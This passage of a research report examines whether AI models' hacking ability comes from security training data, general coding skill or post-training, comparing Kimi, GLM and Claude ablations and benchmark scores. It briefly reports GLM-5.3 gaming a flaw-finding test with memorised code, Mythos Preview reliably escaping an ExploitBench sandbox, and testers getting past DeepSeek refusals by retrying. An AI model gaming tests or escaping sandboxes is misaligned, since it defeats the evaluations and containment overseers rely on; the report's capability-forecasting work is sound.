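The small size of CTF-Dojo favours the second explanation. Successful attempts at 274 puzzles cannot cover much of cryptography, reverse engineering and web security, but they can repeatedly show how a competent attempt proceeds. The second explanation also fits the smaller software model's jump from 0% to the level of its ordinary counterpart, and the small gain for gpt-oss, which had already learned how to work as an agent.

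Yang and colleagues also changed a model's behaviour without training it, by giving GLM 5.2 written guidance on a general procedure for analysing vulnerabilities. The model then carried out the recommended checks on its evidence in 98% of attempts, up from 0.1%. Its CyberGym score rose only from 43.3% to 46.5%, but it had 15 minutes per attempt instead of an hour. The model could evidently already follow the procedure but rarely did so unprompted.

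Repeated attempts offer a more precise test. If a model solves a puzzle with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 2%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in five attempts and 87% in a hundred. If training raises p to 20%, the chance in five attempts rises to 67%. The trained model then looks as if it has gained a new ability, although the original model could already find the solution given enough attempts. A model that lacks the skill entirely has p = 0 and never succeeds.

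In *Cyber-Zero*, the trained models outperformed the originals at every number of attempts from one to five, but five attempts are too few to distinguish a 2% chance of solving a puzzle from no chance. Wallace and colleagues extrapolated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones, which suggests that it can find many of the solutions, but only rarely. Mehta and colleagues cite an argument by Yue and colleagues that, for reasoning tasks more generally, much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from making such rare solutions more frequent.

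The narrow projects are the best evidence for new skill. Llama-3.1-8B's success rate within eight attempts rose from 35% to 88%, which is hard to attribute entirely to better habits, though eight attempts is a small number. The CyberFactory model scored well above GLM 5.2 even when GLM 5.2 had the written guidance, but the two models differ and had different time limits.

On balance, small trajectory sets probably work mainly by bringing out existing ability, while thousands of tasks of one kind can teach something new. This would reconcile two claims from the same lead researcher. *Cyber-Zero* concludes that software skills do not transfer to security without specific training. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that attacks rely on general reasoning and programming, so removing exploit text from training data does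 not remove the ability to carry them out. Both can be true if pretraining supplies the ability and a little practice makes it usable.

Forecasts should depend on why trajectories raise scores. If trajectories bring out existing ability, the first few hundred should raise scores sharply and later ones much less, up to a limit that depends on pretraining. If they teach new skills, scores should keep rising as the variety of tasks grows.

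Four experiments could separate the explanations:

- Give the model several hundred attempts at each puzzle before and after training. If the original model eventually solves nearly the same puzzles, training mainly made its successes more frequent.
- Train one copy on hacking trajectories and another on equally many trajectories of ordinary command-line work. Similar gains would mean that general working habits matter most.
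- Leave one category, such as web security, out of the practice tasks. A gain confined to the other categories would suggest that the model learned specific techniques.
- Pretrain two models, one with security text and one without, then give both the same trajectories. If the trajectories mainly bring out security knowledge, they should help the second model much less.

The last experiment is the most informative for a data mix because it tests pretraining text and later practice together. It is also the most expensive, because it may need models trained on more text than those in Deep Ignorance, which might fail even the high-school puzzles.

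## Developers' own comparisons on frontier models

Training a frontier model twice, once with security data and once without, costs far more than academic teams can afford. The evidence at that scale therefore comes from developers, who choose what to measure and publish. In 2026, Moonshot compared two builds of one model, and Zhipu AI released two models with the same pretrained base. Anthropic said that hacking skill had appeared in one Claude model without targeted training, and that it had tried to limit that skill in another.

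### Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without security data

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, with substantially more post-training compute and reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of tasks at once. As that training increased, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security content in the general mid-training data and security tasks among the reinforcement learning environments.

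Moonshot removed the security data from both stages before releasing the weights but kept the general coding tasks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company as aiming not to release weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

Moonshot measured the effect with an in-house test based on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js. The agent receives the source code, a short hint and the compiled program. It has three attempts per task to run code of its own choosing with the software's protections switched on. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the three scores in the first row below, and the other rows are calculated from them.

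| | Kimi K3 | K3.1 Pro, nothing removed | K3.1 Pro, as released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 33.3% | 90.5% | 81.0% |
| Tasks failed | 66.7% | 9.5% | 19.0% |
| Log-odds of success | −0.69 | 2.25 | 1.45 |
| Implied success per attempt | 12.6% | 54.4% | 42.5% |

The unfiltered build scored 57.2 points more than K3, and removing the data took away 9.5 of those points, or 17% of the gain. But points are harder to earn near the top of a scale, so 17% probably understates the effect. Log-odds correct for this. For a model that solves a share p of the tasks,

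log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)).

On this scale, the removal eliminated about 27% of the gain. The last row of the table shows a similar reduction. If a model's three attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the removal eliminated 28% of the gain in the probability of success per attempt. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%.

The unfiltered build also scored close to the maximum, which makes these figures sensitive to faults in the test. If one task in twenty was impossible because of such a fault, the unfiltered build failed 4.7% of the solvable tasks and the released model 14.7%, so the failure rate tripled. A harder test, on which the unfiltered build solved about half of the tasks, would give a more reliable estimate.

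The small number of tasks is a bigger problem. Constantin also reports a score of 85.7% for a rival model from DeepSeek. All four scores match a whole number of tasks out of 21 (7, 17, 18 and 19), which is unlikely by chance, so the test probably has 21 tasks or a small multiple of 21. If it has 21, removing the data lowered the score by two tasks. By a standard statistical test, a loss at least that large would occur about one time in three even if the data made no difference. A rough 95% interval for the true loss runs from zero to about 30 points, or half of the gain.

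K3's rise from 7 tasks to 17 is much too large to be chance, so most of the new skill probably remained after the removal. The size of the loss is uncertain.

### What survived the removal, and why

The surviving skill might have come from general practice in coding and long tasks, as AISI's view of hacking as a by-product would suggest. K3.1 Pro improved only modestly at coding, scoring 61.2% on Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks, compared with 55.95% for K3. But a small improvement at each step can produce a large jump on a task with many steps, so the modest coding gain doesn't rule out this explanation.

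Leftover security data could also explain the result. Moonshot started from K3, whose pretraining presumably included the usual small share of security text, and removed data only from the later stages. The experiment therefore measures the value of additional security data, as the RedSage experiment did, and is weak evidence about a model that has never trained on any. Any security data that Moonshot's filter missed also stayed in the training data. Because the company filtered both later stages together, the experiment doesn't show whether the text or the practice tasks mattered more.

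K3 already had general agent training, so the gain over it does not come simply from learning to use tools. But K3 is a weak baseline for exploitation. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that when US and UK government institutes tested K3 on ExploitBench, it did not run code of its own choosing on any of the 41 bugs. K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks, so Moonshot's test is evidently easier, and K3.1 Pro's score of 81% on it does not put the model level with the best closed models. Moonshot places K3.1 Pro behind closed models that have been public for at least three months.

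The unfiltered build of K3.1 Pro scored higher than DeepSeek's model, but the released version, which solved two fewer tasks, scored lower. Even that small a loss could be enough for a company that wants to avoid setting a new record with an open model.

The accounts by Maier, Constantin and AsiaOne don't include a general coding score for the unfiltered build, which would show whether the removal also made the model worse at coding, or a test of whether fine-tuning restores the lost skill. At launch, Moonshot offered the model only through its own apps and API and promised the weights by 4 November. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, and the biology filters described earlier took very few resources to undo. The released score therefore measures the model as delivered, and a determined user might get the score back to 90%.

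### GLM-5.3, a second model from the same base

Zhipu AI (Z.ai) released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It has the same pretrained base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, so the two models share all their pretraining data and compute. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3".

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai expanded training with a larger and more varied set of reinforcement learning environments, many of them built by AI agents. The coding tasks resembled long pieces of real work. In one, the model had to find out why a machine learning pipeline had slowed down, fix it and prove that the results had not suffered. Z.ai also added data and environments that rewarded the model for finding security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* also describes deliberate training on cyber tasks.

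Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), gives scores for both models. In the table, the odds of success are p / (1 − p), so a factor of 2 means the ratio of successes to failures doubled. ExploitBench awards partial credit, so its factor is only a rough guide.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym, two-hour limit (exploitation) | 3.3% | 12.1% | 4.0 |
| ExploitBench (exploitation) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 3.7 |
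| AutomationBench (general agent work) | 26.2% | 48.2% | 2.6 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 46.2% | 66.9% | 2.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 81.0% | 88.2% | 1.8 |
| CyberGym (triggering known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 1.6 |

The ExploitGym percentages correspond to 29 and 105 successes on a slightly reduced set of 869 tasks. With six hours per task, the totals were 39 and 130.

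A forecast based on pretraining compute or the pretraining mix would give both models the same score and miss a 30-point rise on ExploitBench. This is the clearest evidence so far that a forecast for a current model has to include post-training.

It is much harder to tell which part of post-training was responsible, because the amount of reinforcement learning, the variety of coding tasks and the number of security tasks all rose together. Each would have its own constant in the earlier forecasts, and one pair of models cannot determine three constants. Z.ai has also not disclosed the training data specific to GLM-5.3, so outsiders cannot calculate the share of security tasks.

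The model improved more on the two exploitation tests than on any of the three general tests, which hints that the security tasks taught it something that coding practice did not. But the model practised finding flaws, and it improved least on CyberGym, the test closest to that practice. This is partly because CyberGym leaves little room for improvement. The best models all score around 84%, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 drops the test as saturated.

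Z.ai calls the skill "emergent" because it developed faster than the company expected. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai intended the model to get better at finding flaws, but the doubled ExploitBench score was an unintended result of the model optimizing for the available rewards. If so, a label such as "vulnerability discovery" on a set of training tasks is a poor predictor of which offensive skills will improve.

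### Mythos Preview and the claim of emergence

Anthropic makes a stronger claim about Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete AISI's 32-step range. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute these capabilities to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made the model better at fixing flaws.

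Mythos Preview was far better at exploiting software flaws than the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Carlini and colleagues gave both models flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine that Mozilla had already fixed. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. In another test, the models searched about a thousand open-source projects for flaws, starting from roughly 7,000 entry points. The results were graded on five levels of severity. Opus 4.6 got above the second level only once, while Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs.

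Outside assessments agree on the size of the jump. Epoch AI, a research group, gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks and judged the model a major advance in developing exploits. AISI found it a step up from earlier models at a time when cyber performance was already improving quickly. Neither assessment shows where the model's skill came from.

Mythos Preview was also much better than Opus 4.6 at ordinary programming. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of changing real software, it scored 77.8% and Opus 4.6 scored 53.4%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*. Mythos Preview's odds of success were therefore three times as high. On ExploitGym, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 tasks and Opus 4.6 on 15, which makes Mythos Preview's odds twelve times as high.

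The difference between threefold and twelvefold does not refute Anthropic's explanation, because a steady rise in general skill could look sudden on ExploitBench. Cheng and colleagues describe the test as having cliffs between its tiers. Only Opus 4.6 and later models gained any control inside the sandbox, and only Mythos Preview reliably escaped it. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a post on the Hugging Face forum, reports that the model improved much more on long agent tasks than on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The author therefore suspects that training mainly strengthened sustained reasoning. That fits Anthropic's mention of autonomy, but leading models already answer most GPQA questions correctly, so they have little left to gain on it.

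### What "not explicitly trained" rules out

A developer can say in good faith that it did not aim for hacking skill, even if it trained on a fair amount of material that teaches it. Maier writes that nobody at Moonshot had trained the model to hack on purpose. Yet the company found security content in its mid-training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning mix, and the model's exploit score fell when it removed them.

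Carlini and colleagues do not give the share of security text in Mythos Preview's training data, or say whether any of its practice tasks involved security. Their statement is best read as describing the company's intentions. It makes a large dedicated programme of hacking practice unlikely, but incidental security data could still account for much of the model's offensive capability.

Model size is another possible cause. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says Mythos Preview is above Anthropic's usual trend in general capability because it is larger. If a larger model gained its hacking skill through general ability, that would be evidence for compute as a predictor and against the share of security data.

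Anthropic made a more precise claim about a later model, Claude Opus 5. In the model's July 2026 system card, the company states that it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, and that any such skill "likely comes from general improvements in capability". Opus 5 nevertheless did far better than its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
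| Open-source projects: any crash found | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Open-source projects: full control | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox: working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

The jump from 2 complete exploits to 99 is good evidence that a model can become much better at cyberattacks without being trained specifically for them. Anthropic reports that Opus 5's largest general gains were in agentic coding, computer use and long office tasks, which on the by-product view are the likely causes of the jump.

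Anthropic describes Opus 5 as comparable to Mythos 5 on many general tests and ahead on some. The two models also find flaws almost equally well. But Mythos 5 produced working exploits in 88% of its Firefox attempts, compared with 52% for Opus 5. General ability, as the usual tests measure it, therefore does not explain this large difference in exploitation. Model size or training data that Anthropic has not described could explain it.

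AISI, however, judged Opus 5 and Mythos 5 similarly capable of attacking the small, weakly defended networks in its ranges, and Opus 5 completed The Last Ones in 8 of 10 attempts. The ranges contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so an attacker can get a long way by patiently combining known weaknesses. This suggests that general skill carries over more fully to network attacks than to writing exploits for hardened software. A forecaster might therefore need specialist data to predict results on ExploitBench but not on The Last Ones.

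Much of a model's hacking skill probably emerges from general coding ability, but probably not all of it. Most of the gain remained when Moonshot removed security data from the last stages of training, and Opus 5 improved enormously without deliberate cyber training. But Moonshot's ablation did not cover earlier stages, and Anthropic has not published one for either Mythos Preview or Opus 5. These results don't show what a frontier model could do if its developer had excluded security text throughout training.

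### Opus 4.7, an attempt to separate coding from hacking

If the two skills were inseparable, a developer could not improve one while holding back the other. Anthropic tried to do this with Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, shortly after it announced Mythos Preview. In the launch announcement for Opus 4.7, Anthropic writes that during training it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities.

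The sentence is almost all that Anthropic has made public about the method, and Natural20's *So Anthropic just launched Opus 4.7* notes the lack of technical detail. Anthropic might have removed data, as Moonshot did, penalised successful attacks during reinforcement learning, or trained the model to hold back on such tasks. The choice matters because a model that has learned to hold back may still have the whole skill, whereas one that has lost knowledge needs new data to regain it. Anthropic also added filters to the finished product that block dangerous requests, but these do not reduce what the model itself can do.

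Mowshowitz takes the cyber scores below from the model's system card. The exceptions are the CyberGym scores of the two Opus models, which gentic.news gives to one decimal place.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (coding) | 53.4% | 64.3% | 77.8% |
| CyberGym | 73.8% | 73.1% | 83% |
| Cybench | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| Firefox: working exploit | 0.8% | 1.2% | 72% |

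Coding improved by almost 11 points, while CyberGym fell by 0.7 points. That drop is about 11 of the 1,507 tasks, well within the range of chance.

A rough calculation gives an idea of what might have happened without the reduction. Opus 4.7 covered 45% of the distance between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on SWE-bench Pro. Had it covered the same proportion of the distance on CyberGym, it would have scored

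73.8 + 0.45 × (83 − 73.8) ≈ 78%.

Its actual score was about 5 points lower, which could be due to Anthropic's efforts. But the calculation is based on a single comparison and assumes that hacking and coding ability rise in step across models of different sizes.

It also depends on how Anthropic ran the test. *Section 3*, hugobowne's summary of the Mythos Preview system card, gives Opus 4.6 a score of 67% on CyberGym. The 73.8% is a revised figure for the same model, so a change in the test conditions presumably added almost 7 points. Comparing Opus 4.7 with the older figure would suggest that hacking skill had risen by 6 points between the two models.

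Other results suggest that the reduction was partial at best. Opus 4.7 partially succeeded in 45.2% of its attempts on Firefox, about twice the 22.8% of Opus 4.6. Both models rarely finished an exploit, and the difference between 0.8% and 1.2% is one exploit if Anthropic ran 250 attempts, as it did for later models. Cheng and colleagues also tested Claude models on 12 smart contracts, which are programs that control money on a blockchain. On one of the contracts, every model failed except Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7.

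Anthropic reported a large gain in coding for Opus 4.7 but a flat score on one cyber test. This is weak evidence that the training method caused the flat score. Moonshot published a result for the build it chose not to release, and a similar figure from Anthropic would show whether the 5-point shortfall on CyberGym was real.

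## Comparing released models: what compute leaves unexplained

Outside testers can give the same tasks to models from different developers, which provides a check on the companies' own comparisons. If training compute determined hacking ability, models would rank in nearly the same order by compute as by score. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two open-weight models released four weeks apart, do not fit that pattern.

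### A larger model with a lower score

In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested K3, the model that Moonshot later developed into K3.1 Pro. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives K3 a score of 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The US models achieved arbitrary code execution on an average of 20 of the 41 bugs, and K3 achieved it on none. Chance cannot explain that difference, because a model with no successes on 41 bugs is unlikely to have a true success rate above about 7%.

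On The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 finished the whole range in one of ten attempts. Its average probably represents less than half of the work because, according to TechInformed, the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge.

K3 is a very large model. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* (2026) lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, while GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 have about 40 billion active parameters. Moonshot has not disclosed how much text K3 trained on. If it was the same 28.5 trillion tokens as for GLM-5, the compute was

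6 × (104 × 10⁹) × (28.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

or 2.6 times the estimate for GLM-5. K3 would have used less compute than GLM-5 only if it had trained on fewer than 11 trillion tokens. That would be about 105 tokens per active parameter, compared with GLM-5's 712. It seems unlikely, because the amount of data per active parameter in open-weight models has roughly tripled each year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

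A ranking by compute therefore almost certainly puts K3 above both GLM models. On ExploitBench, however, K3 outperforms GLM-5.2 but not GLM-5.3. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, compares these three models with two closed models from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 and the stronger Claude Fable 5.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 81.0% | 88.2% | 88.3% | 85.0% | 88.0% |
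| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 46.2% | 66.9% | 67.5% | 58.0% | 69.7% |
| AutomationBench (general agent work) | 26.2% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 41.0% | 46.2% |
| CyberGym (triggering known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 78.1% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (exploitation) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 32.2% | 40.0% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in two hours | 29 | 105 | 36 | 80 | 181 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in six hours | 39 | 130 | 70 | 120 | 247 |

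K3 and GLM-5.3 are within two points of each other on all three general tests but 22 points apart on ExploitBench. Compute would need to have a very strong effect to produce a gap that large. If K3's extra compute accounted for its entire 7.8-point lead over GLM-5.2, and every tenfold increase in compute added the same number of points, GLM-5.2 would have needed about 40 times its compute to match GLM-5.3, which reached its score through post-training alone.

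Part of the gap comes from how Z.ai ran the tests. Its ExploitBench scores for K3 and GLM-5.2 match the government figures to the decimal place, so Z.ai probably copied them, but it ran the GLM-5.3 test itself. It counted an achievement if GLM-5.3 managed it in any of three runs, which gives a higher score than averaging the runs. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published two weeks before the joint test, scores GLM-5.2 at 21.4%, three points lower than the joint figure. Differences in set-up can apparently shift scores on this test by a few points, though probably not by 22.

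Speed matters more on ExploitGym. Z.ai limited the time per task and assumed that GLM-5.3 generates 115 tokens a second and K3 generates 40, so two hours allow up to 828,000 tokens for GLM-5.3 and 288,000 for K3. K3 needs six hours to generate about as many tokens (864,000) as GLM-5.3 can in two. With these roughly equal token limits, GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks and K3 solved 70, which reduces GLM-5.3's lead from almost three times as many tasks to one and a half times as many.

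Others confirm that GLM-5.3 is unusually good at hacking for an open-weight model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues found that it can build complete exploits without human help (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but they cite a September CAISI assessment that also ranks it first among open-weight models for cyber capability. The security data and practice environments that Z.ai added are a plausible cause, though Z.ai did not train it as a dedicated security model (KrASIA, *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*).

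### Did Kimi K3 learn from another model's outputs?

The Decoder suggests that K3 is weak at exploitation because of its training data. Michael Kratsios, a US government science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, in this case those of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's safety filters block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so answers collected from Fable would include plenty of programming and agent work but few exploits. A model trained on them could match the leading models on general tests and fall far behind on exploitation.

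Moonshot has not disclosed K3's training data, so outsiders cannot check the accusation directly. K3's scores fit the explanation, though. K3 is less than four points behind Fable 5 on CyberGym but 46 points behind on ExploitBench.

But Anthropic's Opus 4.8 also has good coding scores and mediocre exploitation scores, so a developer can evidently get this profile without copying anyone. Opus 4.8 scored lower than K3 on all three general tests and on CyberGym, and only 8 points higher on ExploitBench. K3's shortfall is clearer on ExploitGym, where Opus 4.8 solved more than twice as many tasks in two hours, although differences in speed may explain part of that gap too.

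Moonshot's models were also uneven before Fable existed. In November 2025 CAISI tested an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking. It scored half a point below OpenAI's GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge exam, but solved 40% of Cybench tasks, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%. This does not rule out distillation in general, because Moonshot could have used outputs from other models at that time.

The gap may not be specific to hacking. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was level with Opus 4.8 on the science questions of GPQA Diamond (91.4% against 90.9%) but 19 points behind on PortBench, a private test of translating programs between programming languages. Safety filters are not designed to block that kind of work. Models that score equally on well-known public tests can apparently differ a great deal on hard, unfamiliar tasks in any subject, and exploitation may be one more example. A PortBench score for K3 would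 help show whether this explains its weakness. If K3 did nearly as well there as the leading US models, its weakness would be specific to security, as the distillation theory predicts.

Distillation doesn't necessarily leave a model weak at hacking, either. In April 2026 a White House memorandum stated that models distilled without permission do not reproduce the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing GLM 5.1's cybersecurity skills as an example.

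The evidence for distillation from Fable is therefore weak, but K3 probably still had too little practice on security tasks during training. Moonshot's later post-training, which included such tasks, made the model far better at exploitation, so pretraining was evidently not the main limit. For a forecast, the shortage matters more than its cause, which could be that Anthropic's filters blocked the practice or that Moonshot had not created any. In both cases, the number of security tasks in K3's training would have been a better warning of its weakness at exploitation than its parameter count.

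### How far open-weight models lag

If the leading open-weight models have had less practice on security tasks than the closed ones, they should be further behind on cyber tests than on general tests, and they appear to be. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports that in October 2026 GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model for hacking, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the lag on general ability at about three months in December.

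The two figures come from different methods. Barry used the Cyber ECI, an index that Epoch AI built from many security benchmarks. Most of these test exploit construction, according to a summary by jc-aiwiki. Raschka used a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and measured a different model, K3.1 Pro. He found that the first publicly available closed model to match or beat its score was Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days before K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, only because 29 more days had passed.

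This method can make an open-weight model look closer to the frontier than it is. Suppose the best closed model scores 50 and its successor scores 80. The method then assigns an open-weight model scoring 51 the same lag as one scoring 80, because the successor is the first closed model to match or beat either score. Cyber scores have made such jumps. In jc-aiwiki's summary, Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months.

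A fairer comparison takes the general and cyber lags from the same organisation. Epoch AI found that the lag on its general index averaged four months between January and May 2026. On that basis, the extra lag on cyber tests is two or three months instead of three or four, though the comparison is still between one model and an average over several.

Evidence is mixed on whether GLM-5.2 lacked security practice. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found it level with closed models four months older on 70 short security tasks, and with one almost seven months older on The Last Ones, a cyber range. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled on the range because it lacked security skill or because it could not sustain a long plan. CAISI found its cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and its overall ability similar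 to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. By CAISI's measure, GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on cyber and six months behind overall, whereas a shortage of security practice would predict a larger lag on cyber.

K3.1 Pro also counts against explaining offensive cyber capability simply by security data in training. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that, on three new ranges, K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, a closed model released about four months earlier, in June. It did so even though Moonshot had removed security data from the last stages of its training, which fits the earlier results for Claude Opus 5 on simulated networks.

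### Token budgets, tools, refusals and leaked tests

Test conditions can change a score by more than the difference between open and closed models. Lyptus Research used 291 tasks to measure models' time horizons, meaning the length of task (in hours of expert work) that a model completes half the time. It also tested ten security professionals for comparison. GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with a budget of 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

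Lyptus also found that time horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The larger budget was therefore worth

log₂(10.5 / 3.1) × 5.7 ≈ 10 months

of progress. The firm estimates that open-weight models are 5.7 months behind closed ones, so changing the token budget moved this model by almost twice the gap between the two groups.

A token budget distorts comparisons less when it is the same for every model. When AISI raised its budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task and used a larger set of tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models as before. The ranking of models may therefore be fairly reliable even when the scores are not. A ranking is more likely to be wrong if it combines scores from testers who used different budgets.

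Tools and prompts cause similar problems. In CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommended. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Averaging over many models would not remove this error, because it lowers the scores of open-weight models in particular, and their developers tend to publish the most about their training data.

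Refusals can look like a lack of skill. For their capability tests, AISI and CAISI used versions of the US models without the filters that block dangerous requests. CAISI did not remove any tendency to refuse that the models had learned in training, so its scores may understate their full ability. GLM-5.2 refused none of ten exploit tasks in a separate test of safeguards. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, and AISI got past these refusals by trying again.

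The hardest problem to correct is that a model may have seen the test material during training. The company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs the company examined. The model could presumably spot a planted flaw by comparing the altered code with the original it had memorised. This method is much less useful in a real attack, because most real flaws have been in the code since it was written, so the memorised version contains them too.

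Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models, and cutting off internet access does not prevent it. But memory does not explain all of GLM-5.3's skill. The model completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular has reported for an open-weight model. In a test by Epoch AI, it also built working exploits from Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received. It is unlikely to have relied on memory in that test if the fixes came out after its training.

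Public tests generally seem to overstate the ability of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public test data and eight to ten months on those with private data. Possible causes include leaked answers and developers tuning their models for well-known tests. Either could make the general lag look shorter than the cyber lag even if the models' security data did not differ.

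### The regression one would want

A regression could in principle separate the effects of compute, data and test conditions. It would estimate the contribution of each from the scores of many models. For one test, a reasonable version is

log-odds(S_i) = a + b log C_i + c₁ m₁_i + c₂ m₂_i + c₃ m₃_i + g log(1 + R_i) + h T_i + k log B_i + e_i

- S_i is the score of model i, as a share between 0 and 1.
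- C_i is the model's training compute.
- m₁_i, m₂_i and m₃_i are the shares of general code, security texts and exploit data in its training. All other text is the baseline.
- R_i is the number of security practice tasks.
- T_i is the release date, which stands in for general improvements in training methods.
- B_i is the token budget in the test.
- e_i is everything else, including luck.

The other letters are constants to estimate. To compare data with compute, a researcher would fit one version without the data terms and another without compute, and test both on new models.

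This version has eight constants. Separate shares for pretraining and mid-training would make it eleven. The removal experiments suggest that the effect of data grows with compute, and allowing for that in each of the six shares would bring the total to seventeen. The model card and CAISI's report together give ExploitBench scores for only nine models. With nine models and eleven constants, infinitely many combinations of values would fit the scores perfectly, so a perfect fit would not identify the right one.

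No developer of these nine models appears to have published the share of security text in its training data, and outsiders can only guess how much compute the closed models used. Developers of specialised models such as RedSage do publish token counts for their security text, but they tested those models on answering questions rather than carrying out attacks.

Including smaller models would enlarge the sample, but it would add fewer data mixes than models, because the sizes within a family usually share one mix. The study of observational scaling laws used 77 models from 21 families, so its sample contains only about 21 different mixes.

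### Why more models might not be enough

Even with full disclosure, the predictors would rise together. Newer models tend to use more compute, more code and more practice tasks than older ones. A regression can measure the effect of security text only from the part of its variation that compute, date and the other terms do not already account for. The standard error of its estimated effect is

SE(c) = σ / (s × √((n − 1) × (1 − R²)))

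where n is the number of models, σ is the typical scatter of scores around the formula, and s is the spread (standard deviation) of the share across models. R² is the fraction of the share's variation that the other predictors account for.

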